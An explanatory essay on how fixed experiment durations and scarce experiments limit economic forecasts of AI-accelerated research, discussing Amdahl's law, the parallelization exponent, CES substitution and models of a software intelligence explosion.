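# Fixed experiment durations in models of AI-accelerated research

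## Why the length of an experiment matters to forecasts of faster research

Economists and AI forecasters build models to estimate how much faster research will go once AI systems do much of the work that scientists and engineers do now. The models relate research effort to the pace of technological progress. Many of them predict a large acceleration, because companies can copy AI systems and run them at faster than human speed. But more or faster thinking does not speed up some parts of research. Cells grow at their own rate, and a clinical trial that looks for an effect after three months lasts at least three months. Training a large AI model can take weeks or months.

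Models differ in how they treat the time experiments take, and this choice can determine the forecast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy particle physics. How much smaller the gains are depends on how long the experiments take and how many must run one after another.

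### Duration, throughput and serial depth

Experiment duration, or run time, is the calendar time from the start of an experiment to its result. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments finished per unit of time. A laboratory that buys a second incubator doubles its throughput, but each cell culture still takes as long as before. Likewise, a company with twice as many chips can train twice as many models at once without getting any single result sooner.

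Reports of laboratory automation often don't distinguish between completing more experiments and completing each one sooner. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, review an automated chemistry system that finished 688 experiments in 8 days, handling 16 samples at a time. Each experiment would take about half a day by hand, so they estimate a speedup of roughly 40 times. If the system ran its 43 batches back to back, each took about four and a half hours, which is close to half a working day. On that reading, a factor of 16 comes from running samples in parallel and most of the rest from working through the night, so a chemist who needed one particular result would get it hardly any sooner.

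Whether high throughput speeds up a project depends on whether its experiments must wait for one another's results. A round is one cycle of planning an experiment, running it and reading the result. Serial depth is the number of rounds that must happen one after another to reach a given result. Testing ten thousand compounds against one target has a depth of one, since no test depends on another. Choosing a dose and then testing a drug at that dose has a depth of at least two. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, applies the term to training runs, where some computations must wait for earlier ones. He writes that more chips allow more such streams at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten any one of them. The same reasoning applies to rounds of experiments.

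A laboratory with spare capacity can fit a few more successive rounds of experiments into the same time by running follow-ups in advance. If a round has ten possible outcomes, the laboratory can run the follow-up to every outcome and discard the nine it doesn't need. Covering two further rounds this way takes 110 experiments, and covering three takes 1,110, so the method soon becomes impractical.

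A laboratory can run many experiments in only a few rounds, as a recent project shows. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds, and most mixtures incubated for 20 hours. Incubating them one at a time would have taken about 67 years, but incubating each round's mixtures in parallel reduces the total to five days.

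Five days is about 3 percent of six months, so the chemistry did not limit the project's speed. Between rounds, the team changed its reagent stocks, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed and reworked the cell extract. The first three rounds took four months and the last three took two. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) makes the general point that "the bottleneck is iteration". The project cut the cost per gram by 40 percent compared with the best published recipe. But the team also changed the DNA template, the extract and the model's access to software and literature before the fourth round, so the result does not show how much of the reduction came from testing thousands of mixtures and how much from these changes.

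### A running example and Amdahl's law

Suppose a line of research has a serial depth of ten, meaning ten rounds that must happen one after another. In each round, the researchers spend 4 weeks thinking, including planning the experiment and analysing the data, and 8 weeks waiting for the run to finish. Each round lasts 12 weeks, so the whole line takes 120 weeks.

If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the four weeks of thinking shrink to 0.04 weeks, or about seven hours, and a round falls from 12 weeks to 8.04. The speedup is the time research takes without AI divided by the time the same progress takes with AI, which here is 12 / 8.04 = 1.49. If thinking took no time, the speedup would be 12 / 8 = 1.5. Extra laboratories would not help, because each round needs the result of the one before.

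This is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who set out the argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). His subject was the gain from adding processors to a computer. If a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

and as s grows the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − f). In the running example f is one third. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, works a harsher case: if writing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that does it 20 times faster speeds up the whole by 1.235. The formula also works backwards. A tenfold speedup is possible only if the part that AI leaves untouched took no more than a tenth of the original time.

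The limit of 1.5 belongs to a fixed plan of work, with ten rounds and 8-week runs. Shorter runs or fewer rounds would raise it:

| Case | Thinking per round (weeks) | Run per round (weeks) | Rounds | Total (weeks) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 8 | 10 | 120 | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | 84 | 1.43 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 8 | 10 | 80.4 | 1.49 |
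| Thinking 100 times faster, runs half as long | 0.04 | 4 | 10 | 40.4 | 2.97 |
| Thinking 100 times faster, half as many rounds | 0.04 | 8 | 5 | 40.2 | 2.99 |

Going from 10 to 100 times faster thinking adds almost nothing. Halving the runs or the rounds roughly doubles the speedup.

The predicted speedup therefore depends heavily on which hours a forecaster counts as fixed. Hebenstreit and colleagues use an equivalent of Amdahl's law, in which total research time equals compressible time divided by an acceleration factor, plus non-compressible time. Their imaginary project lasts 36 months, with 24 of thinking and 12 of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. Thinking 100 times faster brings the project down to 12.2 months. If the other 9 months of laboratory work also go 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a speedup of 10, and the fixed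 3 months make up 83 percent of what is left. This speedup is far above the 1.5 in the running example because only a twelfth of the original time is fixed, compared with two thirds there. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers the team consulted thought the factor of 25 was too high for running experiments. The sample is small, but the assumption they doubted raises the project's speedup from about 3 to 10.

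### The idea production function

Growth economists rarely count rounds. They use an idea production function, an equation that turns research effort and the present level of technology into the rate of progress:

growth rate of technology = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The lower the parallelization exponent λ, the less extra effort helps when it is all added at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of growth takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given effort produces.

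Trammell and Korinek (2023) use this form in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, their review of the economics of advanced AI. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell lists other work that relies on it, including two models of the feedback loops behind an intelligence explosion.

While people do the research, S grows about as fast as the research workforce. Steady progress then needs a steadily growing workforce, and technology grows at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. AI can change this by tying S to A. If machines do the research, better technology yields more or better machines, which supply more research effort. Put S in proportion to A and the equation becomes

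growth rate of technology = a · A^(λ − β)

If λ is smaller than β, growth slows as technology advances, because ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If λ is larger, every advance raises the growth rate. Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.2 and technology starts out growing at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year. The first doubling takes about 1.3 years and each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into ten years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. No real technology becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before ten years have passed, but it can describe very rapid growth until then. Whether λ exceeds β is an empirical question. The estimates of λ/β that Trammell and Korinek collect range from about one third for the whole economy to about 5 for semiconductors.

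A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress by improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems as researchers, which then find better algorithms. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from AI that can replace every human AI researcher. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability or its effects grow once AI does much of the research, and forecasters usually give it as the time between two milestones.

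The AI 2027 scenario, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, has milestones of this kind. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* summarizes their estimates of how long human researchers would need to move between them without extra chips. Going from an AI that outdoes the best coders to one that outdoes the best AI researchers would take 3.4 years. A vastly superhuman AI researcher would take another 19 years, and an AI much better than any person at every cognitive task another 95. The forecasters then assumed that AI speeds up the work 5-fold at the first milestone, the superhuman coder, 25-fold at the second and 250-fold at the third. Dividing each stage by the speedup at its start shortens the total from 117 years to about 22 months.

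### Where the equation and the waiting time collide

The idea production function has no term for the 8 weeks the experiment takes. With λ = 0.5, a 900-fold increase in research effort makes progress 30 times faster, and a larger increase makes it faster still. In the running example, however, no amount of thinking can raise the speedup above 1.5. Trammell objects to the standard equation because it implies that, with enough researchers, technology can advance arbitrarily fast at any moment.

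The figure of 900 comes from interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), in which five researchers at leading AI companies considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. They expected computing power for experiments to become a bottleneck. Thinking 30 times faster cuts a round of the running example to 8.13 weeks, a speedup of 1.48, but having 30 copies shortens the line of research only if they find a way to do it in fewer rounds.

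*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue for expecting larger gains. It describes an AI company with the usual amount of computing power but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to achieve far less should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to achieve far more. Amdahl's law weakens this inference because slowing down one part of a process can have a much larger effect than speeding it up by the same factor. In the running example, if thinking is 100 times slower, a round takes 408 weeks, which is 34 times as long as before, but if thinking is 100 times faster, the round speeds up by a factor of only 1.49.

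*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises a similar objection to the speedups of 250 and above: they require AI to accelerate nearly every activity in AI research, and some will be hard to speed up. The AI 2027 forecasters had already answered that an AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace even if it carried them out no faster. In the running example, better judgement means fewer rounds, which can raise the speedup above the limit of 1.5. But even a single perfectly chosen round with an 8-week run gives a speedup of only about 15. A speedup of 250 over the original ten rounds would require each 12-week round to fit into 8 hours. AI research can come closer to this than biology can, because many of its experiments are computations that finish quickly, though training a large model takes much longer.

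In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic conceded that he had misread some of the milestones, especially the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but he still found the very high speedups hard to accept. One commenter on the original post had asked him to imagine a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all working 1,000 times faster. The commenter expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster, since it has no experiments to wait for. Amdahl's law also sets no limit on the speedup in this case, because all of the work can be accelerated (f = 1).

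Modellers can represent the time experiments take in four ways. They can use a lower λ, the exponent on research effort, which treats delay as one more reason why extra effort yields less than proportional progress. They can treat experiments as a scarce input alongside thinking, so that a shortage of experiments limits progress however much thinking there is. They can add an explicit gestation lag between spending on research or equipment and being able to use the result. Or they can cap how much research can usefully run at once, as Trammell does with a cap that rises only as the tools for dividing up the work improve.

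## The view that one parallelization exponent is enough

Most models of AI-accelerated research have no separate term for experiment duration. They account for the wait for a reaction to finish only through the parallelization exponent λ, which also covers duplicated work and time spent on coordination.

Suppose research effort rises 100-fold overnight. With λ = 0.7, progress becomes 100^0.7, or about 25, times faster, and with λ = 0.4 about 6 times faster. A 10,000-fold rise gives factors of 631 and 40. The speedup depends heavily on λ, but no value above zero limits it. At λ = 0.1, 100 times the effort makes progress only 1.6 times faster. Enough extra effort could still produce any speedup, although making progress 25 times faster would take nearly a hundred trillion times the effort.

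### Jones and duplicated research

The exponent goes back to Charles Jones's 1995 paper "R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth", which recent work on AI such as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) still cites. Earlier models had implied that twice as many researchers would double the growth rate, but the number of researchers had risen several-fold since 1950 without a corresponding rise in growth. Jones allowed ideas to become harder to find as technology advances, an effect represented by β in the idea production function. He also raised the number of researchers to a power λ between 0 and 1, because people working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, which economists call "stepping on toes".

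Jones meant λ to capture overlap, not waiting, but later authors have used it more broadly. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who wrote Forethought's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion, explain it with the old joke that nine women can't make a baby in a month. But pregnancy has a fixed duration, which the exponent models badly. With their value of λ = 0.6, nine women would have a baby in about 2.4 months, and ninety women in about 18 days.

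### Why past research doesn't reveal λ

Economists can measure research effort by counting researchers or the money spent on them, and they can track how fast a technology improves. When research effort and the technology both grow steadily, dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort gives the ratio λ/β, but not λ itself.

Suppose effort in some field grows by 6 percent a year and its technology by 3 percent, so that λ/β is 0.5. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 and a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.8 both fit this history perfectly. But if effort then jumps 100-fold, progress immediately becomes 100 times faster in the first case and about 6 times faster in the second. To tell the two apart, economists would need cases in which effort rose sharply before the technology had time to change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists such a measurement, of the return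 to research when growth is not steady, among the work still to do.

Modellers therefore choose λ largely by judgement. Davidson and Houlden note beside their 0.6 that they aren't aware of good evidence about its value.

### Davidson's takeoff model and a harsher penalty

Davidson had already used the exponent in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. His model assumes that AI will be able to do every cognitive task once developers train it with enough effective compute, meaning the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He uses the human brain as a guide to how much is enough. Davidson measures takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. During this period, AI takes over a growing share of research on software and chips.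 The model uses an equation of Jones's type to calculate how much the research inputs improve software and chips. This equation includes λ, for which Davidson's best guess is 0.7.

With Davidson's original settings, the model gave a now outdated date of 2040 for full automation of cognitive work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and that with newer data the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 2034.

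A reviewer of the 2023 report argued that a λ of 0.7 overstated the gains from parallel work and lowered it to 0.1, which delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. Another reader made the same change with settings that produce faster progress and found delays of two and three years. These delays are small, given that the change cuts the gain from 100 times the research effort from 25-fold to 1.6-fold. One likely reason is that more spending on training raises effective compute without passing through the research equation. The tests also measured the date of full automation, and λ should matter most after that date, when research effort grows fastest.

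Davidson accepted that his penalty might be too mild, but he gave three reasons to discount the objection. First, when funding for a field grows rapidly, salaries rise, so spending grows faster than the number of researchers and parallel work looks less productive than it is. He had already allowed for this by basing his growth in investment on how quickly the number of people could grow. Second, the average quality of researchers tends to fall as a field expands, whereas each new copy of an AI is as good as the last. Third, a harsh penalty makes it more valuable to run fewer AI researchers at higher speed, so it would increase the boost from full automation.

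As an example of this last effect, suppose a stock of chips can run either 900 AI researchers at human speed or 30 at 30 times human speed, and that λ applies to the number of researchers but not to their speed. With λ = 0.6, the 900 slow researchers make progress 59 times faster than one person would, and the 30 fast ones 231 times faster. With λ = 0.1, the figures are 2 and 42. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.1 therefore raises the advantage of speed over numbers from about 4-fold to about 21-fold.

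Another reader of the exchange had a related doubt about the equation. If coding takes half of the research cycle and AI automates it, the same people work twice as fast. Nobody extra works in parallel, so the reader found it hard to see why a parallelization penalty should apply.

Both points are sound if λ is low because researchers duplicate one another's work or struggle to coordinate. They fail if λ is low because experiments take time. In the running example, a single researcher who thinks 900 times faster gains a factor of only 1.5. Duplication and poor coordination reduce the gain from adding researchers but not the gain from faster thinking, while waiting for experiments reduces both. A forecaster who uses one exponent for both obstacles will therefore be wrong about one of them, whether or not the exponent is applied to faster thinking.

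### Models of a software intelligence explosion

Davidson's later work holds the stock of chips constant and considers only improvements in software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the feedback with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Growth is steady when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

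Papers in this example have no minimum duration. In the accelerating case, the eleventh doubling requires about 115 papers from 1,024 AI researchers, so about nine work on each paper and finish a month's work in three and a half days. The twenty-first doubling takes less than five hours. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the forecasts they draw from this reasoning ignore stepping on toes, and call it unrealistic to assume that ten people can do in one month what one person does in ten months. They expect the penalty to be smaller for AI systems, which can copy themselves and share databases.

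Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson summarize the balance between feedback and diminishing returns in one number, r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Most of their estimates come from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in research effort. For computer vision, Epoch measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers and found an r of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson also allow for improvements that these estimates leave out, such as gains in what AI can do, and their best guess for r is roughly 1 to 4.

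Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought goes on to ask how fast such an explosion would be and when it would end. It uses the equation

growth rate of software = a · (L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(−β)

where L is the amount of thinking, C is the computing power available for experiments and S is the level of software. L grows in proportion to S because AI does the thinking, and C stays constant. The exponent α, which they set at 0.5, gives the weight of thinking relative to experiments. Thinking therefore enters with the exponent λα, which they call p, and r equals λα/β. Three inputs drive most of the results, and p has a smaller effect:

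| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on thinking (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speedup is how much faster research goes on the day AI takes over. The scenario is the same as in the interviews with AI company researchers, with 30 copies of each person thinking 30 times faster. The equation gives a factor of 2.8 for the extra copies and 5.5 for the faster thinking, or 15 together. Surveys and other methods gave between 5 and 28 for AI of about this ability. Davidson and Houlden chose 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

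They derive their r of 1.2 from the 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable AI, and raise it to 4 for techniques that improve a model after its main training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer gain access to ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns worsen as software nears its limits. Only the 1.4 is a direct estimate. The later adjustments involve a good deal of guesswork, and the result is close to 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown.

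They draw values at random from these ranges many times and find a probability of about 60 percent that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it compresses more than ten years into one. A year of progress means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, to which better software and more computing power contributed equally. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

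In this model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 for every positive p, so a lower p slows the acceleration without stopping it. Suppose r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month. With p = 1, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, and without limits, software would reach infinity in 2.7 months. With p = 0.3, the figures are 87 percent and 7.7 months. Davidson and Houlden vary p without changing r, because their evidence is about r. A forecaster who follows them and includes waiting time in p therefore assumes that waiting can delay an explosion but never prevent one.

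### Feedback between fields of research

AI could also do research in fields other than software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model such loops as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. They also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software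 research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the equations give infinite output. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

Six years is enough time for about 39 consecutive 8-week experiments, or for only a few clinical trials with long follow-up. That may be plenty for software research, where many experiments finish in hours, but the schedule is much tighter for the other sectors whose advances the economic loop relies on.

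### How far past data can support the exponent

The best case for a single exponent is that it starts from research as people actually do it. The computer vision researchers in Epoch AI's data waited for training runs, repeated one another's work and attended meetings, and the estimate of r includes all of that. A modeller who estimates the returns to research from this data and then adds a separate delay for experiments risks counting the same waiting twice. The data also includes the ways researchers avoid waiting, such as choosing shorter experiments or working on a second project, which the running example leaves out.

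Forecasters apply the exponent to increases in effort unlike any in the data, an extrapolation Trammell calls implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that, oddly, this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled about every nine months, which with an r of 1.4 means that cumulative research effort doubled about every 13 months. Effort therefore grew several hundred-fold from 2012 to 2022, which is not far from the 900-fold jump that Davidson and Houlden consider, but the growth was spread over a decade. When effort doubles in a year, an 8-week experiment holds back few projects for long, and researchers have time to reorganize their work around it. If effort rises 900-fold overnight, the same 8 weeks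 can become the main constraint.

The running example shows how the error grows. If thinking becomes twice as fast, a round shrinks from 12 weeks to 10, a speedup of 1.2. An exponent of 0.26 fits that result exactly. The table applies the same exponent to larger increases:

| Thinking speed | Actual speedup | Speedup predicted with λ = 0.26 | λ that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
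| 10 times | 1.43 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| 100 times | 1.49 | 3.36 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 times | 1.50 | 6.15 | 0.06 |

No constant exponent fits all four rows, because the exponent needed falls towards zero as thinking gets faster. The mismatch is small for a 2-fold or even a 10-fold increase, but at 1,000-fold the predicted speedup is four times the actual one.

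## The view that scarce experiments cap the speedup

If λ is above zero, enough extra research effort can produce any speedup. Other modellers treat experiments as a separate input that thinking can only partly replace. In their models, a company with a fixed supply of experiments approaches a maximum speed of progress, however many AI researchers it runs.

### Where the cap comes from

These modellers usually combine the two inputs in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists also use to describe how labour and machinery together produce goods:

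research effort = (α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of thinking, C is the supply of experiments or of the computing power to run them, and α is the weight of thinking. ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ percent more computing power per employee.

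To find the cap, set L and C to 1 for research as it is today, then let L grow while C stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The first term disappears and leaves

maximum speedup = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, the cap is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 32 at σ = 0.83 and 2 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 the cap disappears and the function becomes L^α · C^(1−α), the form Davidson and Houlden use in their model of a software intelligence explosion.

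| σ | ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |

Amdahl's law is the row with σ = 0.5, where the function becomes 1 / ((1 − α) + α/L), with α as the share of the work that AI accelerates. In the running example, α is one third, so the maximum speedup is again 1.5. If σ is above 0.5, researchers can partly make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing better ones.

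At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes algorithmic progress depend only on the computing power spent on research. This simplifies the mathematics and is a fair approximation if chips limit progress much more than staff do. In this model, automating the researchers would not speed up progress unless it also freed or produced more chips.

### What AI companies' spending reveals about σ

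The value of σ also determines whether a software intelligence explosion can sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function into the idea production function and hold computing power for experiments constant. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. If σ is exactly 1, αλ must be larger than β, which is the condition r > 1 in Davidson and Houlden's model. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off, so progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning each idea makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a human team of constant size would then also produce an explosion.

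They estimated σ by comparing what AI companies paid for staff and computing power with how much of each the companies used. The data were 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies raised computing power per employee by an even larger proportion. This gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that computing power and thinking could easily substitute for each other and that there would be no cap on the speedup.

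Whitfill and Wu's second estimate counts experiments instead of computing power, because an experiment on a model of nearly the latest size needs more chips as AI models grow. They divided each company's research computing power by the computing power it used for training, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if more staff could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

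The second estimate assumes that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research computing as on training. Whitfill and Wu's only evidence for that ratio was a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, as part of the quantity to explain.

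The first estimate is less secure than its standard error suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, it fell below 1, to 0.89, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. They prefer neither specification outright. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result.

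Both estimates also treat every employee as equally good and equally fast. No company could hire people who thought 50 times faster between 2014 and 2024, so company spending in those years is little evidence of what such people would achieve.

### Davidson's case for a higher cap

Epoch AI raised the compute objection using an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who found a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) converts this to a maximum speed of about 6 times today's pace. He says economists' estimates of ρ generally range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speeds of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

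Davidson thinks most of these values are too low for AI research. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited thinking. They could run smaller experiments, make every part of the software more efficient, design tests that yield more information and stop unpromising runs early. A washing machine factory with unlimited labour has no comparable options. Unlike the other options, stopping runs early shortens experiments directly.

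He also doubts that the economic estimates can be extrapolated so far, because they often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Doubling the thinking raises research effort by 33 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 41 percent at σ = 1. Ordinary measurement error can hide a difference that small, but with 10,000 times the thinking, the predicted speedup is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 100 at σ = 1.

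Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that a sudden influx of workers is at first held back by a lack of equipment, but that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and equipment, so σ is 1 in the long run. Davidson argues that fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks. But they could do so that quickly only if they could find better methods without long experiments, so the argument is partly circular.

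He also argues that the economic estimates describe adding more workers, whereas AI would also supply smarter and faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher from the level of the median employee to that of the best would make progress 6 times faster. That would be a large gain from judgement alone, but it is a small group's guess about a hypothetical company.

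The most important argument against this view is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow in proportion to S, the level of software, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The growth rate becomes a · S^(λ − β), and the condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β. Scarce experiments would then slow the acceleration at first but not prevent it.

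A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments yield useful results, and that efficiency gains don't increase the number of these experiments because the latest models also grow as software becomes more efficient. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. One reader disputed this fall, arguing that a company that increases its training budget 100-fold can still spend half of it on 500 runs at a thousandth of full scale. Each leading company may therefore have kept its supply of near-frontier experiments constant.

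Another reader pointed out that computing power for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human research labour had grown by only three or four. With a low σ, the slower input should have become a severe bottleneck by now, but it hasn't. Davidson found this a persuasive argument against the version of the function that uses raw computing power, but less so against the near-frontier version, in which the supply of experiments has barely changed.

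He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1 and the cap at 32 or more. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. He also says that the exact value within his range makes little difference until thinking has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That seems to understate the effect, because with 1,000 times the thinking, progress speeds up 32-fold at σ = 1 and 10-fold at σ = 0.83, a threefold difference.

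A cap of 32 on research effort may imply a lower cap on progress. Davidson and Houlden raise combined effort to the power λ = 0.6, and 32^0.6 is 8. With σ at 0.83, progress in their model could therefore never be more than 8 times faster than today, which is the median speedup they assume on the first day of full automation.

### Experiment throughput in the AI Futures Model

The forecasters behind AI 2027 put no limit on experiments in their original forecast. In December 2025 they replaced it with a larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in which experiment throughput depends on coding labour and the computing power for experiments. Including experiments made their forecast for a superhuman coder about a year later.

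The model first adds up the coding that people and AI systems do on each type of task. It combines the types with a CES function whose ρ is −2, so a type of task that AI still does badly holds back the total. It then raises the total to the power 0.5 to convert parallel uplift into serial uplift, so having four times as many engineers counts the same as having engineers who work twice as fast. Early in 2026, the forecasters estimated that existing AI was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which converts to a serial uplift of 1.34.

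Computing power has its own exponent of 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as 4.5 times as many. The two adjusted inputs then enter a second CES function:

experiment throughput = (α · (L^0.5)^ρ + (1 − α) · (C^0.65)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is coding labour, C is computing power for experiments, and the median ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87. With equal weights, 32 times the coding labour raises throughput only 2.2-fold, and ten times the computing power doubles it. Ten times as much of both raises throughput a little less than fourfold.

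The cap on progress from unlimited coding depends on α as well as σ. At σ = 0.87, the cap is 87 with equal weights and about 20 if coding has a weight of 0.37. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for the cap runs from 2 to 201, which includes almost all the caps implied by the disputed values of σ. They based these parameters on estimates of how human researchers would fare with, for example, ten times the computing power or unlimited coding help, and no one has run either experiment.

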